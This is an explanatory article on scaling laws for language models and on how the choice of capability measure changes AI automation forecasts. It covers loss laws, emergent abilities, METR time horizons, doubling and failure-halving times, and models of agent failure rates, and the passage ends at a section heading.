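# Scaling laws for AI across work tasks, and how the choice of capability measure changes automation forecasts

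## What a scaling law is, and what it means to measure AI capability on work tasks

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to existing models and then use to predict how well a larger or later model will perform. The usual input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though some laws use the model's release date instead. The best-known early scaling laws for language models, from 2020, predicted a model's error in guessing the next word of a text. More recently, economists and AI evaluators have fitted similar formulas to measures of work, such as the length of programming task a model can finish or the minutes it saves a consultant.

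A scaling law that takes a model's release date as its input is also a forecast. Extending the line far enough gives a year in which models should be able to do most of some kind of work. These forecasts differ partly because the forecasters measured different things.

### Scaling laws for loss

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the right token, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss. Training compute, the number of operations this takes, is about six times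 the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a power law. For training compute *C* the law was

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as the way of cutting text into tokens. The formula applies when training data are ample and the model has the best size for its compute budget. Because the exponent is so small, progress is steady but expensive: ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A model with a loss of 3.0 would go to 2.67 after a tenfold increase and to 2.38 after a hundredfold one. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. On a graph with logarithmic axes the relation is a straight line, and this was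 its practical appeal, since a laboratory could train small models cheaply and extend the line to a large one.

The line cannot run on for ever. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can reach zero loss, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that their own equations for compute and for data would contradict each other at some larger scale. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, built a floor into the formula. With *N* for parameters and *D* for training tokens, their fit was

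L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss an ideal predictor would still have. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model is trained on more text.

The two groups also disagreed on how to use more compute. The 2020 results implied that ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger, trained on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues, who had trained over 400 models, concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on nearly every test. A re-analysis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*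 (2025), found that the resulting rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, holds under three ways of counting parameters.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work traced the error in the first advice to choices of method, including which parameters to count and how carefully to tune small models. Both groups had smooth curves and a lot of data, but their extrapolations still differed. No accepted theory could settle the disagreement, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason loss follows a power law as unclear. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the law as a "local empirical model". Formulas for work tasks call for even more caution because they rest on far fewer data points.

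### Why a lower loss does not identify the jobs a model can do

Gopher and Chinchilla are a convenient test case because they differ in loss at equal compute. Putting their sizes into the formula above gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, a difference of 3%. The average score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, but the gain was very uneven. The score rose from 44.5% to 56.5% in professional law, while it fell from 43.0% to 38.6% in econometrics and from 37.0% to 32.0% in college mathematics. Yet Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, including the mathematics part. A drop of a few points on one exam may be chance, but nobody could have predicted the 12-point rise in law from a 3% change in loss.

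Loss averages over every token of every kind of text equally, but most tokens have no bearing on whether a piece of work is usable. One wrong figure can ruin an audit report while barely changing the average. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would carry over to useful tasks. They compared the problem to economic growth, where the particular technologies behind the growth can't be identified from the smooth total.

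Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how scores on 46 academic test sets from an earlier experiment changed as loss fell. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in set-up also affected the results. One test of common-sense reasoning had an erratic trend in one research group's experiments and a clean one in another's. The tests used short questions rather than work tasks, and Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better technique may remove some of the irregularity.

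Lourie's later paper with Cho and others is more hopeful. It relies on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that two models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they trained on the same data. This is compatible with the 39%, because equal loss can go with equal skill even if nobody knows in advance which skill arrives at which loss. But competing companies train on different data, which seriously limits the finding's use in forecasting. The original loss also does not capture everything that now drives progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

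### The measures in use

To measure how well AI models can do work, researchers test them on tasks. The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of tasks of a given kind that a model completes to a stated standard. Who applies the standard matters a great deal. On an automatically scored task, a program can mark the result right or wrong, for example by checking whether software passes its tests. On a judgment-scored task, such as writing a strategy memo, a qualified person has to assess the result.

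Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer. A success curve plots the success rate against the time a human needs for the task, and its slope measures how much success falls when that time increases tenfold. Researchers state the slope in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, which is 0 at 50% success and about 1.39 at 80%.

The time horizon is a point on that curve. It is the task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known series. A two-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against the common mistake of reading it as how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

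The same curve gives two measures of how fast AI is progressing. The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double, and the failure halving time is how long the failure rate on tasks of a fixed length takes to halve.

Time saved measures how much faster people finish tasks with a model's help. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks to do with one of 13 models or with none. He found that a tenfold increase in a model's training compute was associated with a 6.3% reduction in the time taken. An expert grade is a score that someone experienced in the field gives to finished work, whether a model produced it alone or a person produced it with a model's help.

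A capability index gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The AI company Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before on the company's own index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which reported on a METR review of Anthropic's internal data. METR added that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, might overstate the real gain.

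### Work tasks, and four claims about them

Economists who study automation usually start from tasks rather than whole jobs. They take these tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation through a list of short task statements. An invented example is "prepare monthly sales reports for managers". Such a statement doesn't specify a length, input files or a standard of success, so nobody can give it to a model as it stands. Someone first has to write a specific instance of the task, such as a one-page report for a particular manager based on a given set of sales figures.

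*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the MIT FutureTech research group, is the largest study of this kind. The researchers used GPT-4 to pick out O*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time, and collected 12,078 written instances of 6,648 such tasks. Workers with experience of the job checked that each instance was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and graded several models' attempts from 1 to 9. Models scored highest in the installation, maintenance and repair job family, at 69.0%, but that is a percentage of the written instances in the sample, which excluded purely physical activities.

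A headline figure from such a study can support four different claims: that a model can do a task, that it assists a worker, that it automates the task without edits, and that firms adopt it. Forecasts often conflate these claims.

Capability is what a model can do under test conditions. METR gives three reasons why even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its human completion times resemble those of a new hire or freelancer who does not know the project. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also less messy than most paid work, which involves other people and results that no program can score.

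Assistance is a gain to a worker who stays in charge of the task, and it doesn't necessarily increase with capability. When Merali had experts grade the results, the quality of the models' solo work rose with training compute, but the quality of work people did with their help stayed flat from one model generation to the next. He interprets this as people stopping once the work is good enough. The participants had only a plain text chat with limited tools, which may have held the better models back. Even so, a forecaster who used the models' solo grades to predict the quality of assisted work would have predicted an improvement that did not occur.

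Automation without edits is a stricter standard, since the output has to be usable as delivered. On the scale used by Mertens and colleagues, grades 4 to 6 mean that the output helps but needs revision, and grades of 7 and above mean that it needs none. Across all their models, 60% of outputs reached at least a 7 (minimally sufficient), 49.7% reached the quality of an average worker, and 27% surpassed it. The same data could therefore fairly be reported as AI being able to do 60% or 27% of these tasks, depending on the quality required.

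Whether firms adopt AI depends on cost, trust and the effort of reorganizing work, as well as on what models can do. Mertens and colleagues make their warning about labour markets conditional on adoption. A gap between capability and use exists even inside a leading AI company. Infobae reports that Anthropic's researchers told METR their research advances mainly with AI help, not through fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, some employees estimated that AI made them as much as twelve times faster. METR gave those answers very little weight, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

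### Three open questions

The most basic question these measures raise is whether one law fits all kinds of work. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially in several domains outside software, but their lengths differed widely between domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons in software and legal work, for example, grew at the same rate, a forecaster could apply the software trend to legal work with a fixed delay, but if the rates differed, the delay would change from year to year.

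If no single law fits, how well a forecast holds may depend on features of the task, such as its length or whether it is agentic, meaning that it requires several steps with outside tools such as files, spreadsheets or email. How the task is scored may matter as much. According to Newsroom America, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reported that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.

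Changing the measure can move the predicted date even when the models stay the same. In a small example, METR (2026) enlarged its pool of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The overall shift was within the earlier estimate's margin of error, but over ten doublings the 20-day difference adds up to 200 days. The dispute over real work is much larger. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google, that forecasts built on benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of research task that models can handle in practice, and that the gap is widening.

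## How the choice of measure changes the apparent speed of progress

Researchers can turn one set of test results into several measures of progress, which may change at different speeds. A model family that makes slightly fewer errors with every release may fail nearly all long tasks for years and then start to pass them. Its time horizon can double every three months while its success rate on a typical task rises by less than ten percentage points a year. Simple arithmetic can produce both patterns without any sudden change inside the models, and a forecaster who overlooks this can easily mistake an effect of the measure for a property of AI.

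### All-or-nothing scoring

If a task requires ten correct steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the model completes the task with probability *p*^10.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of wrong steps | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

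Between 0.5 and 0.9, errors fall by one per row, but completed tasks do not increase evenly. Someone who counted only completed tasks would see almost no progress over the first three rows, then see a useless model become fairly useful.

This calculation is central to a dispute about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used the term for abilities that are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2022) similarly claimed that general performance follows a predictable trend while performance on a specific task can jump without warning. Arithmetic was a prominent example, because accuracy on longer sums seemed to stay near zero in the smaller versions of GPT-3, an early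 OpenAI language model, and then climb steeply in the larger ones.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. They started from the loss, which falls smoothly as models grow. A loss of 0.69 per token corresponds to a 50% chance of producing the right token, and a loss of 0.105 to a 90% chance. If an answer has *L* tokens and all of them must match, then roughly

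accuracy = e^(−L × loss)

A smooth fall in the loss becomes a steep rise in accuracy, and longer answers make the rise steeper. Small test sets exaggerate the effect. A model that is right 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test with 100 questions, so it will probably look unable to do the task.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, roughly the number of tokens that must change to correct the answer, performance improved steadily. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict rule.

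They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language tasks. Possible jumps appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring rules. Two rules, exact string match and a multiple-choice grade that gives no credit for a near miss, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps an earlier researcher had marked by hand. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the multiple-choice grade vanished when the researchers scored the probability the models gave each option.

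Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but that others persist. One kind of jump appears when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points and the results fall into two groups instead of spreading around an average. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

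Schaeffer and colleagues show that a sudden rise in finished work need not come from a sudden change in the model. It is easy to read too much into this result when forecasting automation. All-or-nothing scoring is often the right standard for work, because switching to a smoother measure does not make a faulty report usable.

Even if errors fall smoothly, the rise in task completion is hard to time because small mistakes in forecasting per-step accuracy compound over many steps. If a forecaster expects 85% accuracy per step and the true figure is 90%, the predicted completion rate for a ten-step task is 20%, while the actual rate is 35%. For a fifty-step task, the rates are 0.03% and 0.5%, a 17-fold difference. These calculations also assume that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real models.

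### From a success curve to a doubling time

Most work tasks don't come with a known number of steps, so researchers use the time a human needs as a stand-in for length. Mertens and colleagues fit a single equation to many models and tasks:

log-odds of success = a + d × date + b × log₁₀(task time)

Here *date* is the model's release date in years, *a* sets the starting level, *d* is the yearly gain in log-odds, and *b* is the slope, which is normally negative. METR's original method instead fits a separate curve for each model, without a date term, and then fits a trend through the resulting time horizons. METR also measures task time in doublings rather than tenfold steps, so multiplying its slopes by 3.32 puts them on the same scale as those of Mertens and colleagues.

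The doubling time follows in a few lines. A time horizon holds the success rate fixed, so the left side of the equation has to stay constant. As newer models come out, the term *d × date* grows, and the task time has to grow enough to cancel it. Doubling the task time adds 0.301 to its base-10 logarithm, which lowers the log-odds by 0.301 × |b|. The time needed to make up that loss is

doubling time = 0.301 × |b| / d

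The slope is in the numerator of the doubling-time formula, so if two kinds of work improve at the same rate, the one with the flatter curve has the shorter doubling time. The example below uses a gain of 0.36 log-odds a year with two slopes. The flatter slope comes from workers' grades of job tasks, and the steeper one comes from Mertens and colleagues' re-analysis of METR's software data.

| | Slope −0.27 | Slope −1.08 |
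|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Success a year later on a task that starts at 60% | 68% | 68% |
| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 10.8 months |
| Growth of the time horizon in one year | 21.5 times | 2.2 times |

A worker whose tasks all take the same time would notice no difference between the columns. The gain of 0.36 is also realistic for the job tasks. Mertens and colleagues found that success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from 60% to just over 70% in about five quarters, or around 0.35 log-odds a year.

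The difference comes from the slope of the success curve, which plots success rate against task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. When the curve is nearly flat, success barely falls as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the curve lengthens the time horizon much more than the same rise in a steep curve would. Mertens and colleagues warn that in the extreme case, a trivial rise in an almost flat curve makes the doubling time extremely short, although there has been virtually no additional automation. In about half of the job families they studied, they could not distinguish the slope from zero, so a doubling time would mean very little there. They prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

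The failure halving time avoids this problem. If a share *f* of attempts currently fail, the same equation gives

time for the failure rate to halve = ln[(2 − f) / (1 − f)] / d

With a gain of 0.36 log-odds a year, a failure rate of 40% takes 2.7 years to fall to 20%, regardless of the slope. A journalist could therefore accurately describe the same progress as a doubling every 2.7 months or a halving of the failure rate every 2.7 years. Mertens and colleagues report failure halving times of 2.2 to 2.8 years for tasks that take humans between five minutes and a day.

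Success rates also distort the apparent speed of progress, because yearly gains in percentage points shrink as the success rate approaches 100%, even if the log-odds rise at a constant rate. Under the logistic equation, the yearly gain in success is *d* times the success rate times the failure rate. If *d* is 0.36 a year, a model gains 9 percentage points a year when it succeeds half the time, but less than 2 points when it already succeeds 95% of the time.

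Solving the formula for *d* also shows that two similar published doubling times, METR's estimate of 89 days since 2024 and the 2.7 months for job tasks, reflect very different underlying gains. With a slope of −1.08, a doubling time of 89 days requires a gain of about 1.33 log-odds a year, nearly four times the 0.36 on the job tasks. At 1.33 a year, success rates would rise from 10% to 90% in 3.3 years, compared with 12 years at 0.36.

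Mertens and colleagues distinguish between a "crashing wave" and a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow band of tasks within a short time. In a rising tide, success improves gradually on short and long tasks together. Two fields can have the same doubling time and still differ in which pattern workers experience, so a worker can't tell from the doubling time alone how much warning to expect.

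### The distance from 50% to 80%

Few employers would accept work that is wrong half the time, so forecasters often look at the 80% horizon too. Success rates of 50% and 80% are 1.386 apart in log-odds, so the gap between the two horizons is

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 10^(1.386 / |b|)

With a slope of −1.08, the 80% horizon is about 19 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and with a slope of −0.27 it is about 136,000 times shorter. For example, the pooled curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted to all their models crosses 50% at roughly 100 hours of human work and would cross 80% at under three seconds. The second figure is an extrapolation, since the study contained hardly any tasks under a minute. It means that the average model in the study did not reach 80% on any realistic length of task. Frontier models did somewhat better, but their predicted 80% horizon never exceeded about five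 minutes during the period the study covered.

A slope of −1.08 is flatter than METR's own figures imply. METR's original paper gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of about 4 corresponds to a slope of about −2.3. Pooling may explain the difference, since a curve fitted to weak and strong models together tends to be flatter than any single model's curve. Mertens and colleagues checked for this effect in their own data and found that, with few exceptions, single models did not have systematically steeper curves. If −2.3 is the better figure for software, the contrast in the example grows. A gain of 0.36 log-odds a year would then mean a doubling time of 23 months, and METR's doubling time of 89 days would require a gain of 2.8 log-odds a year.

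Measurement errors also change the estimated horizon more when the curve is flatter. If chance or a slightly lenient grader raises the measured log-odds by 0.1 (2.5 percentage points near 50% success), the horizon grows by 24% on a slope of −1.08 and more than doubles on a slope of −0.27. The uncertainty is large even on METR's steeper curves. METR (2026) states that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for Claude Opus 4.5 because the strongest models had begun to exhaust the task set.

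There is also some disagreement about what an 80% horizon should mean. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, distinguishes two definitions. A "typical" horizon refers to a task of average difficulty for its length, and a "marginal" horizon refers to a task drawn at random from all tasks of that length. The definitions agree at 50% but differ at 80%, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes under the typical definition and 0.8 minutes under the marginal one.

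Moss first took METR's figure to be a typical horizon. He withdrew that description after a METR researcher replied that the figure was closer to a marginal horizon, because METR fits its curve to all attempts on all tasks of a given length. He still doubted that the figure fitted either definition. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and found 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's, not several times shorter. He guessed that the very low figures came from tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured. He recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both, only 60% of the estimates fell within a factor of three of the measured time. Random errors like these make tasks of different lengths look more alike than they are and flatten the curve.

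Errors of this kind don't seem large enough to fully explain the flat slope for job tasks, where workers estimated the times themselves. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to turn a true slope of −1.08 into −0.27, although they accept that errors in the times may have flattened the curve somewhat.

### A constant failure rate

The slope has such a strong effect on doubling times and 80% horizons that it matters where it comes from. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple answer for METR's tasks. Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human work. Its success rate then declines like the quantity of a radioactive isotope:

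success rate = 0.5^(task time / 50% horizon)

The ten-step calculation also applies when task length is measured in minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because it has to succeed on both days.

Unlike the logistic equation, this one has no separate slope, so the ratio between horizons is fixed. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. Assuming the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025, Ord calculated that the 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about four years after.

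METR's data fitted a constant failure rate reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, compared with a predicted 0.32, and the difference was within the margin of error. The 50% and 80% horizons had also doubled at almost the same pace, every 212 and 213 days, as they would if the failure rate per minute halved about every seven months. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks in a row and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. Humans seemed to do better. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%.

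Job tasks don't fit a constant failure rate. If 60% of attempts succeed at some task length, a constant rate predicts that 0.6^10, or 0.6%, will succeed at ten times that length. Mertens and colleagues found that success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in length.

### Linked critical steps

Mertens and colleagues offer an account that allows for both steep and flat curves. In their account, a task requires a number of critical steps that depend on one another, and a fatal mistake in any of them makes the output unacceptable. The number of such steps, *N*, grows with the task time *T*:

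N = N₀ × T^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) describes how closely linked the work is. If γ is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many linked steps. If γ is 0.25, it has only 1.8 times as many, because most of the added work is in parts that don't depend on one another. A long report made of many separate entries might have a γ this low, while γ would be closer to 1 for a long computer program, where an early error spoils everything built on it.

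On the other side of the comparison is the number of linked steps that a model can get through before its first fatal mistake. This number varies from attempt to attempt. Mertens and colleagues assume that its logarithm follows a logistic distribution with spread σ (sigma), and that newer models raise its average by an amount ρ (rho) each year. An attempt succeeds if the model can get through at least as many steps as the task requires. The result is exactly the success curve given earlier, with

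b = −γ / σ and d = ρ / σ

The account predicts that curves will be steep where long tasks are closely linked and flat where they are not, and that newer models will raise the whole curve without changing its slope. The job data are consistent with the second prediction, since the slope was −0.27 for frontier models from 2023–24 and −0.28 for those from 2025. But larger models had a steeper curve than smaller ones (−0.32 against −0.23), which the equations can't account for unless γ or σ depends on model size. A forecast that relies on models getting bigger therefore can't assume that the slope will stay the same.

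Mertens and colleagues attribute differences in slope to how closely linked the work is. But a flat curve could equally come from a large σ, meaning that performance varies a lot for reasons unrelated to length. The distinction matters for the choice of measure. Substituting the two expressions into the formula for the doubling time gives

doubling time = 0.301 × γ / ρ

and σ cancels out. If job tasks are flat because they are loosely linked, the short doubling time exaggerates progress in the way the earlier table suggests. If they are flat because results are highly variable, the doubling time still correctly measures how fast models are getting better at long chains of steps, and the variability is what keeps success rates from rising faster. A fitted slope gives only the ratio of γ to σ, so it can't decide between these readings. Someone would have to count the dependent steps in a sample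 of tasks directly.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in 2026. The analyst Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times:

success rate = exp[−(task time / s)^k]

Here *s* sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI models, all significantly below 1, and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get.

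*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve could have this shape even if the failure rate within each task were constant, because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of six minutes. The agent then succeeds on average at 75% of six-minute tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks, where it completes half of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones. The resulting slope is about −1.09, close to the −1.08 for METR's data and far flatter than if every task had the same constant failure rate. In this example, the failure rate seems to fall with time only because the agent has already failed the hard tasks.

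Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao makes it precise by showing that a logistic success curve can arise from constant failure rates that differ between tasks whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. In that range, the curve is also compatible with failure rates that rise during a task. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same curve.

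Running the same agent on the same task several times helps show whether its failures are a matter of luck. If they are, the agent will often pass one run and fail another, but if each task is simply solvable or unsolvable for that agent, the runs will agree. Zhao calculates how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed on both of two runs half of the time. If the failure rate is constant within each task, this length is half of the ordinary horizon. It is less than half if the failure rate falls during the task and more than half if the rate rises.

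METR has published the individual runs, so Zhao could try this. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval included only values implying a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data release, the intervals included only values implying a rising rate, even when he compared only runs launched at different times. The results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five strong models that he could test this way gave the same result, but none of the ten strong models did when he kept only the tasks on which people had been timed.

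All of this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, above all that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even a real rise could mean that errors build up during a task, or that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time a task takes humans. Researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths to separate these explanations.

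A simpler statistic supports a similar conclusion. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, counted how often repeated runs by one AI on one METR task either all succeeded or all failed. If each run were independent and success depended only on the AI and the task's length, this would happen in about 60% of cases, but it happened in 83%. A two-hour 50% horizon is therefore closer to "the model reliably does about half of two-hour tasks" than to "the model has an even chance on each two-hour task". This makes the model more useful to an employer than a 50% success rate would imply, provided that someone can find out which tasks it does reliably.

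### Where the fitted curve may mislead

The curves look almost identical in the middle, where most of the data are, but diverge towards the ends. For each curve, the table shows how many times shorter the horizons for more reliable work are than the 50% horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3 times shorter | 7 times | 69 times |
| Logistic, slope −2.3 | 4 times | 9 times | 99 times |
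| Logistic, slope −1.08 | 19 times | 108 times | about 18,000 times |
| Logistic, slope −0.27 | about 136,000 times | about 137 million times | about 10¹⁷ times |

The bottom row clearly doesn't describe real work, since applying it to the pooled curve for job tasks gives a 99% horizon of a few trillionths of a second. The upper rows give more sensible values but have hardly more support at 99%. Ord reports that the Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, yet the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, and he considers the 99% horizon deeply uncertain. For work that requires 99% reliability, the estimated horizon currently depends more on the choice of formula than on any measurement.

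The same difficulty affects predictions about future models, which also involve success rates that nobody has yet observed. Most of the job tasks lay in a range where Mertens and colleagues estimated success at between 44% and 67%, but their projections run above 88%. They caution that another formula could give materially different results there. They tried one alternative, based on the same kind of curve as Hamilton's, and it gave similar projections. This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing two formulas with similar shapes is a weak test.

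Even in the middle, the relation between human time and difficulty may not be a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs, allowing for a curve. They found that difficulty hardly changed between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, while the relation outside that range was close to a straight line. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 of their scores, and most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

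This changes METR's overall trend surprisingly little. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a general ability score for each AI, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to horizons calculated with a straight line. The steady rise on the chart may therefore be a good record of growing ability, even where the labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation should stay nearly straight for tasks longer than METR's current ones, which go up to about 30 hours.

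The date term in Mertens and colleagues' equation is open to the same kind of doubt, because it assumes that log-odds rise by the same amount every year. Moss fitted four trends to METR's recent data: one straight, two that accelerate in different ways, and one that levels off. All four fitted equally well. The first three all reach a time horizon of one month, but the one that levels off almost never does.

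## Software tasks timed by human experts

METR estimates a time horizon by assembling a set of tasks, timing people on them, having AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the agents' results. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR presented the method in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR has since revised the task set twice, and its estimate of the speed of progress has changed.

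### Tasks, people, agents and the curve

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian give implementing a function and training a classifier as typical examples. A four-minute task might only require looking up a fact online. Each task comes with written instructions, a place to submit the answer and a program that scores it. METR wants every task to be one coherent piece of work. It would treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand short tasks, because many people could divide them up. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

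METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to work as fast as they can. METR typically collects about four attempts per task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's estimate instead.

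To test an AI, METR connects it to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. Staff adjust the scaffold using a small practice set of tasks, then start six independent runs on each task in a larger test set. Each run has a time limit and a token limit. Reviewers then look for cheating and check whether the token limit was too tight. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

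The last step is a separate logistic curve for each AI:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(task time in minutes)

Here α reflects the AI's overall ability, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. The right side equals zero at the 50% horizon, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. An AI with α = 4 and β = 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 256 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 37 minutes. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives less weight to each task in a large family. A family of nine tasks counts three times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of nine times.

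METR then plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. A straight line through the frontier models means that horizons are growing exponentially, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### The trend since 2019

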